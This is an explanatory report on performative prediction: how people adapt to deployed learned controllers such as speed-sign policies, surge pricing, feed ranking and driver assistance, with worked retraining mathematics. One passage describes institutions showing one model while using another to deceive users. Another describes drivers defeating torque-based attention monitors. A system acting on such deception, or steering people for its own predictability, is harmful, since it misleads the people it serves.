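# How people adapt to deployed learned controllers, and what evaluation misses as a result

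## What learned controllers are and why people's responses escape testing

A learned controller is a system that engineers fit to data and that then acts repeatedly on people or traffic. Such systems now post speed limits on highways, price taxi rides, choose what people read and share the driving in ordinary cars. People learn how a controller behaves, and many change what they do in response. A lasting change, deliberate or not, is called behavioural adaptation. Engineers mostly choose and test a controller on evidence of what people did before it existed. If people then adapt, the controller will perform differently on the data that its own deployment produces. The difference between its performance before and after deployment is called the evaluation gap.

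Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority would change the economy it described. Statistics and machine learning developed without this idea, and their standard formulation assumes that no model can influence the process that produces the data. Researchers did not develop a formal theory of models that influence their data until 2020, when they named the phenomenon performative prediction.

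### Four controllers

On Interstate 24 near Nashville, a learned policy has set the limits on 67 electronic speed signs along 17 miles of road since March 2024. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*. Each sign's controller uses traffic speed and occupancy (roughly, the share of time a vehicle is over the sensor) from its own sensor and the next one upstream, plus the limit that the next sign downstream is about to show. Every 30 seconds it picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program towards actions that earn a higher score. The score penalises high limits in congested traffic, and rewards a smooth step-down in speed before the back of a queue and a high limit wherever traffic allows one. Hand-written safety rules can overrule the controller's choice.

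Uber's surge pricing raises the fare in a small zone when ride requests there exceed the available drivers. Uber lists the inputs as current requests, driver availability and forecast market conditions, and says it aims to restore the balance between riders and drivers. Its engineers may not optimise exactly that balance. Uber's *Marketplace Factors That Might Affect Pricing* shows more clearly that pricing is fitted to data. In certain cities, a route's price may vary with historical data on demand and on price elasticity, meaning how strongly demand falls when the price rises.

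The For You feed on the social network X ranks posts using a user's record, including the topics they follow and the posts they have already been shown. According to the notes X published with its code, a neural network predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post in various ways, and the feed scores the post with a weighted combination of those probabilities. X trains the network to predict engagement accurately, and the weights determine how much each kind of engagement counts. PPC Land, a trade news site, reported in January 2026 that X ranks posts using these predictions instead of hand-engineered features.

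The fourth example is the steering policy of comma.ai, the company behind the driver-assistance software openpilot. The policy takes in images of the road and sets the steering. *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, a 2025 paper on its training, describes a simulator built from recordings of human driving. The simulator supplies both the images and the action that counts as correct, so training moves the policy towards what the human data imply a driver should do. The paper leaves speed control for later work. A system that controls both steering and speed while the driver must keep watching the road is usually called partial automation.

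The repetition in the definition matters because people can learn little about a system from a single encounter, whereas a commuter who passes the same signs twice a day has many chances to learn. People also adapt to hand-written rules, but a controller fitted to data depends on how people behaved in that data, and engineers who retrain it will build the changed behavior into it.

In some cases, people's response is also the system's whole purpose. Surge pricing is meant to draw drivers in and make some riders wait, and a lower speed limit is pointless if nobody slows down. The stated aims of these four systems cover at most that immediate response, and not what people will do after some months of practice.

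### How people respond

The least deliberate response is getting used to a system. A driver whose car has kept its lane for weeks without incident may start to look away for longer, even with no idea how the software works.

A strategic response is an adaptation in which people act on a belief about how the controller works to get a better result from it. For example, a pedestrian who believes that automated cars always give way can step out in front of one, expecting it to stop. The belief may be wrong, as long as it guides what the pedestrian does.

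People also read a controller's output as information about the world. When a speed limit sign drops to 40, a driver can infer a queue ahead and leave at the next exit, a response separate from obeying the limit. Responses to information can move the outcome away from what was predicted or toward it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner contrast a traffic service that predicts a clear road, which drivers then fill, with a video platform that predicts a viewer will like a video. The platform displays the video prominently, which makes a click more likely.

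Other responses change the data the controller takes in. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a deliberate case, in which a patient exaggerates their symptoms at discharge because they know the hospital uses a model to decide who needs follow-up care. That patient is also exploiting a known behavior of the system, so one act can fit two of these descriptions. People can also change the data without meaning to. When a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. If the borrower defaults, the default enters the next round of training data and appears to confirm the model's rating. The paper also describes a loop that shifts the data without anyone adapting, in which a bank lends only to applicants its model approves and therefore collects repayment records only for them.

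All of these need to be distinguished from changes that would have happened anyway. Fybish and Susnjak call a shift exogenous if it comes from outside the model and endogenous if decisions based on the model cause it. An ageing population changes who arrives at a hospital whatever software the hospital runs, while a triage system may itself alter when and how patients turn up. On a highway, exogenous causes would include snow, fuel prices and new housing at the far end. Nobody can observe whether a change would have occurred if engineers had never switched the controller on, and a before-and-after comparison mixes the two kinds of shift. The theory of performative prediction avoids this difficulty by definition, since its central object, the distribution map, describes only the data that result from using a particular model. An engineer looking at a drifting sensor log still has to work out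 whether the controller caused the drift.

### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

The two ideas that writers cite most often here come from 1970s economics. Early in that decade, central banks began to set monetary targets, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had picked. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that year that a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry on his own phrase, he calls it a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. The version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's restatement from 1997. The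 American economist Robert Lucas made a more developed argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Forecasting models of the period showed higher inflation going with lower unemployment, and Lucas objected that this pattern depended on what people expected prices to do. A government that set out to keep inflation high would change those expectations, and the pattern would disappear. He concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". A good record of short-term forecasts doesn't show that a model will hold under a new policy, because forecasters earn that record while the old policy is still in force.

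Goodhart's law fits the exaggerating patient well. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) applies it to that situation. A statistician fits a prediction rule to clean historical data and publishes it, and later applicants alter their details wherever the gain in their score outweighs the effort or expense. The more weight the rule gives to a detail, the stronger the incentive to alter it. But the law does not cover everything on the list above. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drivers leaving a concert. A navigation app predicts that a small country road will be fastest, and the road jams because many drivers believe the prediction and take that road. Goodhart's law does not apply here because nobody manipulated a measure and the app was not holding travel time to a target.

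The Lucas critique fits the country road better, since it concerns choices that depend on what people expect, and the app changed their expectations. But Lucas reasoned about people who decide optimally given what they know, and that poorly describes a driver whose attention slips after a few quiet weeks. The critique also doesn't give the size or speed of a response. Lucas expected adaptation to be slow in most cases, but he thought a tax surcharge that the government announces as temporary would change spending at once. He also held that outsiders can predict people's responses to a new rule only when people understand the rule, and a policy stored in a neural network is hard to understand. Econometricians have since argued about how much of the failure of real forecasting models comes from his mechanism and how much from shifts with other causes.

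### What four common tests hold fixed

Developers usually test a controller with some mix of replay, simulation and limited trials before deploying it at full scale. Each method has to treat something about people as constant, and what it treats as constant matters.

In a replay test, the controller receives recorded data, and engineers judge the choices it would have made. The method is inexpensive and uses real human behavior, but that behavior cannot change in response to the controller. Suppose that in a recording one car braked and the car behind it braked in response. If the software now driving the front car does not brake, the car behind still slows down, for no reason. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) describes such replay as "inherently non-reactive". Even a test that lets the controlled car move freely can have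 the same limit. *DriveE2E* (2025) presents a benchmark for self-driving software in which the car under test steers through a simulated scene while every other road user follows a recorded path, and it lists their lack of reaction as a limitation.

The Nashville team ran a variant of replay with live data, streaming current sensor readings from the highway into their algorithm and examining the speed limits it produced before connecting it to the signs. Drivers that day were responding to what the signs showed, not to the algorithm's limits. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani pointed out in 1954 that a prediction can affect events only if it is public. Replay examines a controller's outputs while they are still private, so the navigation app could score perfectly on every past concert without showing how drivers would respond to its directions.

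In a simulation, a controller's outputs can have effects, but only on simulated people. Zhang and colleagues trained their speed-limit policy in a traffic simulator with 5% of drivers complying with the signs, because they expected low compliance on the real road. (Effective compliance is higher, since a driver who obeys also slows the cars behind.) They then tested the policy at several other compliance rates. This guards against a wrong guess about the rate, but it does not represent a rate that falls over six months because drivers have decided that the signs are too cautious, or rises because they have come to trust them. Lucas objected to this kind of assumption, in which the parameters of human behaviour stay fixed while the policy changes.

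Self-driving researchers have put much work into simulated road users that react. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tests whether surrounding vehicles in a simulator respond sensibly when the automated car departs from the recorded drive. Popular benchmarks do not establish this, because they mostly score how realistic the simulated traffic looks. But *ReactSim-Bench* covers only reactions within a scene, over seconds. A simulated driver can brake correctly for every cut-in (a lane change into the space directly ahead) and still never learn that the automated car always yields, as a real driver might over a winter of commuting. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a developer who knew in enough detail how people respond to each possible model could simulate the whole process and train against it. This would solve the problem, but the knowledge is hard to get if nobody has yet deployed anything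 similar.

Short trials replace the artificial people with real ones who are new to the controller, and what those people know stays roughly fixed during the trial. *D³-Subsidy* (2026) describes a test of a learned system for driver subsidies that the ride-hailing company DiDi ran in one city from 1 to 7 February 2026, with a random half of orders going to the new system and the rest to the existing one. Seven days give drivers time to accept or refuse individual offers, but probably not to work out when subsidies tend to appear and plan a shift around them. The random split makes learning harder still, because drivers receive offers from both systems and cannot easily tell which system produced a given offer. *ALIGN-HOLD* (2026) describes another DiDi trial, of a controller for matching riders with drivers, which ran for 28 days in five Brazilian cities in May and June 2026 and assigned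 traffic to the old or new version by half-hour periods. Four weeks give people longer to adapt, but they are adapting to an alternation between versions that will end with the trial. Short trials can also overstate people's lasting response, when people try something new for a few days and then lose interest. Short trials work best for measuring responses to information, some of which appear within minutes.

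Developers have good safety reasons to start with a trial on a small share of the population, and they can run it for as long as they like, but everyone outside the trial carries on as before. If the navigation app advises one concert-goer in a hundred, the country road stays clear and the advice looks excellent. Rarity also removes people's reason to learn how the system behaves. A pedestrian who meets an automated car twice a year has no occasion to discover how readily it stops, and a video maker gains little by catering to a ranking that only 1% of viewers receive. Raising the share to half, as in DiDi's subsidy trial, solves the problem of rarity but not that of interference, the effect of one person's treatment on the outcomes of others. Both halves of the orders drew on the same pool of drivers, so a driver attracted to one order by the new system was not available for another.

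## The mathematics of a model that changes its own data

Under mild conditions, at least one forecast will still come true after everyone has heard it. Grunberg and Modigliani proved this in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did Herbert Simon in a paper on election forecasts the same year. Morgenstern's argument against economic forecasting suggests instead that a forecaster would have to keep correcting a published figure forever, because people would react to each correction and change the outcome again.

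Suppose a candidate wins 56% of the vote if a pollster announces 50% for her, because her supporters turn out for a close race, but 52% if the pollster announces 60%, because some of them stay at home. The first announcement is too low and the second too high, so if the result changes gradually as the announced figure goes from 50 to 60, the two must match somewhere in between, in this case at about 54%. In general, let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes ŷ, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof by noting that anyone who draws R from the left edge of a square to the right edge without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal, where R(ŷ) = ŷ. This requires R to be continuous. If every forecast below one half makes an event certain and every other forecast prevents it, no forecast comes true.

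The theorem proves that a correct forecast exists but doesn't give a way to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a forecaster would need to know the whole of R, including how far people believe the forecast, and might never learn it. The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to mean that a forecaster who keeps correcting the forecast will eventually get it right. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that he had misunderstood it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that in an economy with uncertainty a statistically correct public forecast may not even exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. Buck's question about repeated correction is still the practical one for learned controllers, because engineers correct them by retraining.

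### The distribution map and a pricing example

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to machine learning in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field of the same name. They replaced the single forecast with a model with parameters θ, which makes a separate prediction for each person. They replaced R with the distribution map D(θ), which gives the data that appear once engineers deploy θ. Under this map, the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before it.

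A loss function scores how badly a model does on one data point, and Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on data from a distribution D. The performative risk of a model is its risk on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's risk on the data it produces. A model θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower risk when all are measured on D(θ), the data that θ produces.

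The map from models to data has sensitivity ε if any two models a distance d apart produce datasets at most εd apart. The distance between datasets here is the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one dataset into the other.

A shop that sells one product at one price illustrates these definitions. Once its customers have settled into their habits, the shop sells 100 − cp − p units a week at a price of p dollars. The term cp is the sales lost because buyers have learned to avoid the shop, and the last term, p, is the sales lost because shoppers come in, see the price and leave. In the main example, c = 1. The shop has long charged $20, so it sells 60 units and earns $1,200 a week.

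The shop now fits a model to its records. Suppose the shop knows that each extra dollar on the price puts off one shopper a week, but has not considered buyers' habits. Its records appear to show a fixed pool of 80 willing buyers, so the model predicts sales of 80 − p units at price p. Predicted revenue, p(80 − p), is highest at a price of 40, where it equals 1,600. The shop charges 40, buyers learn to stay away, and the pool shrinks to 60. The shop then sells 20 units and earns 800.

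### Two parts of the risk

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk in a way that locates the error. Let φ be the old model, whose deployment produced the existing data, and θ the new one:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The term before the bracket is the loss on current data, which an ordinary test measures. The bracket is the evaluation gap, the change in loss that deployment causes. If the loss is negative revenue, then at a price of 40 dollars the loss on current data is −1,600 and the bracket is +800, because 20 fewer people are willing to buy at 40 dollars each.

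The split also implies two ways to get a low performative risk. A firm can fit its model well to people as they are, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or it can push people towards behaviour that the model predicts well, which they call steering. Hardt and others have defined a measure, performative power, of how far a firm can steer people. Steering, as defined, need not be good for the people concerned. In *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026) retell a coin-flip example from the 2020 paper as one about loans. Suppose that, without any effect from the model, 70% of one group of applicants would repay and 30% of another. The lender's scores push the groups further apart, since a poor score makes repayment harder. With a moderate effect (ε = 0.2 in their formula), the stable model leads to repayment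 rates of 75% and 25%. The optimal model exaggerates the difference in its scores and produces rates of about 77% and 23%. Its loss is lower because the weaker group defaults more and so has become more predictable.

After the bad week at 40, the shop retrains on the latest data, as most engineers would. It finds a pool of 60 buyers and cuts the price to 30. Some of the lost customers come back, so the next round of data supports a higher price. The table assumes that buyers finish adjusting before each retraining.

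| Model | Price | Revenue predicted from the previous data | Revenue earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |
| After one retraining | 30 | 900 | 1,200 |
| After two | 35 | 1,225 | 1,050 |
| After three | 32.5 | 1,056 | 1,138 |
| Where it settles | 33.3 | 1,111 | 1,111 |

The gap changes sign from one round to the next and shrinks to zero. The price is performatively stable at 33.3, meaning the best price according to the shop's own data is the one it already charges, and the model's predictions are exactly right. An engineer who watched only the evaluation gap would see no problem, even though the shop now earns 89 dollars a week less than it did before it had a model.

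The best price is 25, which earns 1,250. Retraining never stops there, because a model fitted to the pool of 75 buyers at that price recommends 37.5 and predicts earnings of 1,406. If the shop charges 37.5, it will earn about 938. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because nothing in the data contradicts the model, though a better one may exist. Checking whether a model is stable takes one dataset and one refit, but confirming that it is optimal requires knowing how people would respond to every other model.

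### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a stable model if three conditions hold. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later stated the theorem in a slightly more general form. Suppose that

- the loss is γ-strongly convex in the model, so that as the parameters change, the loss curves upward at least as sharply as a parabola whose second derivative is γ;
- the loss is β-smooth in the data, so that moving a data point by one unit changes the slope of the loss by at most β;
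- the distribution map has a sensitivity ε below γ/β.

Then exactly one model is performatively stable, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. After k rounds, the retrained model's distance from the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the initial distance.

The proof compares two models a distance d apart, each deployed and then retrained on the data it produces. By the definition of sensitivity, the two datasets are at most εd apart. By smoothness, this difference changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd at any given point. The best model for a dataset lies where the slope is zero. Since the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, a change of βεd in the slope can move that point by at most βεd/γ. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, every round brings any two models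 closer, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeated retraining from any starting model converges to the same model, which retraining leaves unchanged.

In the shop, the data point is the size of the pool, z = 100 − cp, and the loss is −p(z − p), or p² − zp. The slope of the loss in p, 2p − z, rises by 2 for each dollar of price, so γ = 2, and changes by 1 for each extra buyer in the pool, so β = 1. Raising the price by a dollar removes c buyers from the pool, so the sensitivity is c. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence if c is below 2, and each retraining multiplies the error by at most c/2. With c = 1, the error halves each time, as the table shows, and after the first model the shop needs ten retrainings to get within a cent of the stable price.

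At c = 2, the swings never shrink. A shop that starts with a price of 20 moves to 30, then back to 20, and so on. When c is above 2, the swings grow. At c = 3, the stable price is 20, but a shop that starts a dollar above it moves to 18.5, then 22.25, then 16.6, then 25.1.

The 2020 paper's version of the theorem also requires β to limit how fast the slope changes as the model's parameters change. This makes β = 2 in the shop, so the theorem guarantees convergence only for c below 1, and the main example falls just outside that range. The version without this requirement is more useful here because it gives the exact point at which the shop's prices stop converging.

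Perdomo and colleagues also showed that, for a strongly convex loss, the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The two models are therefore close when people respond weakly. In the shop, L is the highest price it might charge. If L is 50, the bound allows the stable price and the best price to differ by 50 dollars. They actually differ by 8.3 dollars, so the bound is correct but too loose to help in choosing a price.

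### What fails without each condition

The 2020 paper includes a counterexample for each condition, and they fail in different ways.

Strong convexity matters most, because ordinary machine learning can often do without it. Suppose a model is a single number between −1 and 1, its loss is that number times the outcome, and the outcome is a small positive fraction of the deployed number. For any fixed nonzero outcome, the loss is linear in the model, so the best choice is at one end of the range. Deploying 0.1 makes the outcome slightly positive, so the best choice is −1. Deploying −1 makes the outcome negative, so the next choice is 1. Retraining then alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small the fraction is.

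Without smoothness, the loss can have a kink, and a small change in the data can flip the slope. Perdomo and colleagues built such a loss, for which retraining alternates between 2 and a negative number whose magnitude grows as the sensitivity shrinks.

In the third counterexample, the outcome is too sensitive to the prediction. The outcome is 1 + εθ, where θ is the model's prediction, and retraining sets the next prediction to the last outcome. When ε = 1, each round adds 1 to the prediction, so no stable model exists. When ε > 1, predictions diverge unless the model starts at the stable point.

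In all of these cases the data change gradually with the model, but real responses sometimes jump. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. A tiny change in the model can move a student across the cut-off, which changes whether they get help and can sharply change their real prospects. No finite sensitivity covers a jump like that, so the theorem doesn't apply.

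### People who respond on purpose

The distribution map describes how data move, but not why. Strategic classification, an older line of work, supplies one mechanism, which Hennessy and Goodhart also used: applicants alter their details when the gain outweighs the cost. When a bank publishes a scoring rule, its applicants' combined choices make up D(θ). This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a move and the other responds. The bank's best rule in this game is the performatively optimal model.

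Perdomo and colleagues simulated this with 18,357 real credit records. Applicants could alter three of ten features, such as the number of credit lines they had open, and faced a penalty that grew with the square of the change. Under these assumptions every applicant shifts the same distance, and a smaller penalty makes the sensitivity higher. In a smaller version with two features, retraining settled close to the optimum when the sensitivity was low and swung back and forth when it was high. Of the sensitivities they tried in the full version, only 0.01 met the theorem's condition for retraining. Because a formula generated the applicants' responses, the simulation is evidence about the mathematics but not about how borrowers behave.

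The simulation also assumes that changing a feature leaves the applicant's real chance of default unchanged, which is often wrong. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, describe a car insurer whose model uses a car's colour and its number of safety features. A customer who picks another colour gets a cheaper policy but is just as likely to make a claim, while one who adds safety features lowers both the premium and the risk. They also cite a study of insurers that set premiums by monitoring drivers for a limited period. Drivers changed how they drove while monitored, and the insurers' predictions got worse.

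Assuming that people calculate their responses perfectly causes a technical problem. If a bank approves every score of 600 or more and applicants know this exactly, everyone who can reach 600 moves to precisely 600 and nobody else moves. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report three objections that Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues raised to this assumption in 2021. First, real data often do not show such sharp jumps. Second, no stable model exists if some fraction of people do not respond strategically. Third, the optimal rules burden applicants more than the rules that follow from a broad range of other assumptions about behaviour. Jagadeesan and colleagues proposed adding noise to the responses, so that some people overshoot the cut-off, some fall short and some misjudge where it is. D(θ) then changes gradually as the cut-off moves, and the optimal rule becomes less harsh. The noisy version also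 better describes the drivers and riders in this report, few of whom could state the rule they are responding to.

Because people act on the rule they believe is in force, an institution can gain by showing one model and using another. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues study institutions that do this, such as an airline that displays one fare on comparison sites and charges a different fare on its own site. In the shop example, suppose buyers decide whether to stay away based on an advertised price of 10, regardless of what they pay at the till. The shop could then charge 45 and earn 2,025, while an honest seller could earn at most 1,250. The extra profit would last only until buyers began to learn from what they paid. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues also let the institution count the harm deception does to users as a loss to itself, for instance out of concern for its reputation, and found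 that this was not enough to protect users.

### Slow habits and outside drift

We assumed in the table above that people adapt faster than the shop retrains, so buyers have fully adjusted to each model before the next one replaces it. Between retrainings, the shop's mistake keeps costing it money. At 40, it loses 400 dollars a week compared with the old price.

Many responses build up more slowly. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the response depend on the population's current state as well as on the model, and gives conditions under which retraining still reaches an equilibrium. Suppose the shop's buyers make half of their remaining adjustment each month. In the first week at 40, the shop earns the 1,600 that its test predicted, so a trial that ended then would confirm the prediction. Weekly earnings then fall to 1,200 after one month, 1,000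 after two and 900 after three, and eventually approach 800.

Retraining is calmer when buyers' habits change slowly. If the shop retrains every month and buyers adjust only halfway each time, its prices run 40, 35, 33.75 and 33.4, approaching the same stable price of 33.3 without overshooting. In this example, prices converge for any c below 6 instead of 2. With a strong response, say c = 4, monthly retraining would settle while yearly retraining would produce ever larger swings. However, buyers who noticed any swings might hold out for the next low price. Brown and colleagues pay particular attention to groups that gain the information and resources to respond at different speeds. A retrained model is then fitted to a mixture of people who have adapted to its predecessor and people who are still adjusting to an older model.

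The world also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data at time t as a mixture:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ

Here Pₜ is a distribution that the model cannot affect, and αₜ is its share of the data. They proved that retraining can tolerate more sensitivity when this share is larger. The limit rises from γ/β to γ/(β(1 − α)), where α is the smallest value of αₜ over the period. If half of the shop's customers are tourists who never return and so never learn, the shop can retrain safely up to c = 4.

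The drawback is that the stable model itself may now move. Lee and Zrnic bound the total extra loss from lagging behind it, and the bound grows with the total distance the stable model moves. Retraining on recent data therefore works well when outside demand drifts slowly and badly when it changes abruptly. The mixture adds an independent part to the data but leaves D(θ) unchanged, so it does not describe drift in D(θ) itself, such as buyers becoming quicker to walk away over the years.

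### When nobody knows the distribution map

The theory's main weakness as a practical tool is that everything so far depends on c, which the shop does not know. If the shop has only ever charged 20, its records show a pool of 80 buyers. That fits a town with 80 potential buyers who never learn (c = 0), one with 100 who learn at c = 1, or one with 120 who learn at c = 2. The best price is 40 in the first case, 25 in the second and 20 in the third. Years of further records at the same price would not help the shop tell these cases apart. The shop also can't check whether the condition of the retraining theorem holds, because the sensitivity is c.

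Engineers can retrain without knowing the map, since each deployment supplies fresh samples from it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review proofs that even updating a model after every data point leads to the stable model, again if the sensitivity is below γ/β and the samples are not too noisy. Frequent redeployment works well when people respond weakly, but when they respond strongly, it is faster to collect more data and fit the model more fully before releasing it.

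Using older data can relax the condition on sensitivity. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proved that retraining on data from several past deployments converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone. When the shop with c = 3 started at 21 and used only the newest data, its price swung further from 20 each time. If it instead averages all the data since it started, its price goes to 18.5, 20.4, 20.1 and then 20.0, because each new response has less influence than the one before.

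Farina and Perdomo removed the condition altogether. They consider any learning method with "no regret", meaning that over time its average loss is no worse than that of the best single model, judged in hindsight on the same data. They proved that a mixture of all the models such a method produces, with one picked at random for each use, is stable up to an error that shrinks as the run gets longer. The proof assumes nothing about how people respond. For example, an event might be certain to happen if the forecast is below one half and certain not to happen if it is higher. Retraining on only the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1, while retraining on all outcomes so far makes it hover around one half, and the event happens about half the time. No fixed forecast would have done better on those outcomes. A single stable model may not exist in such problems. Where one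 does exist, finding it can be PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as a class of fixed-point problems for which no fast general method is known.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) offers another way to keep retraining under control when feedback reinforces itself. Its example is the video platform whose predictions help to make themselves true, with watch time in place of clicks. Hardt assumes that watch time is a fixed measure of quality plus β times the prediction, where β is now the strength of the feedback. If β is above 1, plain retraining inflates the predictions without limit. A heavy enough penalty on large predictions, a standard technique called regularisation, makes retraining converge for any positive β. The predictions are then too large or too small by a common factor, but they still rank the videos by quality, which would be enough for a feed that only needs an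 order. The error is a common factor only if the feedback is equally strong for every video. Hardt shows that when the strength varies, the proportions between predictions change.

These methods all reach stability, but the shop example showed that stability can be worth little. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a forecaster can always find accurate public forecasts efficiently, even when responses jump, which Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had left open. He also proved that a forecast can pass every such test of accuracy and still have the highest performative risk of all the options. Suppose that announcing a 50% chance of a bank run leaves depositors so unsure that a run happens half the time, while announcing 0% would calm them and prevent it. Both announcements are accurate, so retraining would never correct the 50% forecast,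 even though it gives no information about when runs occur.

Kühne and colleagues look for guarantees that hold before anyone has responded, by limiting the model to inputs whose relation to the outcome people cannot change. The insurer could use safety features and leave out colour. Customers might add safety features to get a lower premium, but they would then also have fewer accidents. The method doesn't require knowing what people want or how they will try to get it, but it does require either knowing which inputs people can alter and how the inputs cause one another, or having data from several different settings. It also assumes that people's responses affect the outcome only through the inputs, which would be false if, for example, drivers took more risks because they felt well insured.

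The remaining reply is to estimate the map, the only reply that would lead the shop to a price of 25. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that methods for finding the optimum usually need a mathematical model of the response, and that fitting one from samples introduces its own error. With a modest number of samples, a roughly correct model can still beat a method that makes no assumptions. If the shop knew only that c is at most 1, it could use its existing records to rule out every price below 20, because even the most favourable response would earn less than 1,200.

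To estimate c, the shop has to vary the price. Hardt shows that two rounds of retraining can be enough. If each retrained model is a fixed amount plus a fixed multiple of the last one, the shop can calculate both numbers from those two rounds. The shop's prices went from 40 to 30 to 35. The second change is −0.5 times the first, so the shop can calculate the stable price of 33.3 without further rounds. In this example, the ratio also gives c = 1, which the shop can use to work out the best price.

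The same calculation easily goes wrong. Suppose that while the price is 30, a factory closes and this alone removes 10 buyers from the pool. The next retraining recommends 30 again. The second change is zero, so the shop wrongly concludes that its prices have no effect on the number of buyers. In Hardt's equations, when the environment drifts, the ratio of successive changes isolates the feedback only with further assumptions about the drift.

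Varying the price at random would help to separate its effect from outside causes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make a similar point about models that score individuals. If the score is a smooth and fixed function of a person's features, the effects of the score and the features may be impossible to tell apart. Randomising does not solve the problem of slow adjustment, though. If buyers make only half of their adjustment in the first month, a shop that compares a month at 40 with its record at 20 will find that the pool has shrunk by 10 instead of 20. It will estimate c as 0.5, choose a price of 30 and expect to earn 1,350 a week. Once its customers have fully adjusted, it will earn 1,200, the same as it earned at the old price of 20.

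## Drivers who learn what a driver-assistance system tolerates

The rate at which the shop's customers adjusted was invented, but researchers have measured how real people adjust to partial automation. They lent people a car, filmed them for a month and compared their last weeks with their first. Most of this work comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that belongs to the insurance industry, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

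### How a car checks that its driver is paying attention

In partial automation, adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, while lane centering steers. Neither can handle everything on an ordinary highway, so most systems include a monitor that warns drivers who seem to have stopped watching the road. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, note that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking, so a monitor can only infer attention from behaviour. Some monitors use steering-wheel sensors that detect touch or torque (the turning force of the driver's hands), and others use a camera that follows the driver's eyes or head.

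The 2020 Tesla Model 3 that Mueller and colleagues studied had a driver-facing camera, but Autopilot did not use it at the time and relied only on steering-wheel torque. If the sensor detected no force for a while, the display showed an icon of grey hands on a wheel, a flashing blue light and a request to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did nothing, the icon turned red and a tone sounded, and then two tones. In the last stage, the tone became continuous, the car slowed down and the driver lost Autopilot for the rest of the trip, which researchers call a lockout. The first stage lasted up to about 15 seconds and the second up to about 10, but the software sometimes moved on sooner or skipped a stage. Carmakers treat the timing details as proprietary, so drivers have to learn them from experience.

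A driver could end a warning by moving the wheel slightly, even while reading a phone. In about half of the first reminders that did not escalate, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but was apparently not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. A driver who gets a warning while holding the wheel and watching the road could reasonably conclude that the warning has little to do with watching the road. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that if a system trains people to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do exactly that.

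### Volvo drivers over four weeks

*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (IIHS, November 2020) gave the first results from the earliest of the month-long studies, which had 20 drivers. Ten drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation, and ten drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control only. The Volvo drivers were reportedly more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start. IIHS then found errors in how the team had coded the Volvo video. The researchers recoded all of it and left out the Evoque drivers, whose footage had not gone through the same checks. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) therefore covers only the ten Volvo drivers. It counts drivers as disengaged when they were handling electronics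 or had both hands off the wheel. In the corrected data, disengagement with Pilot Assist was more than three times as likely after a month as at the start.

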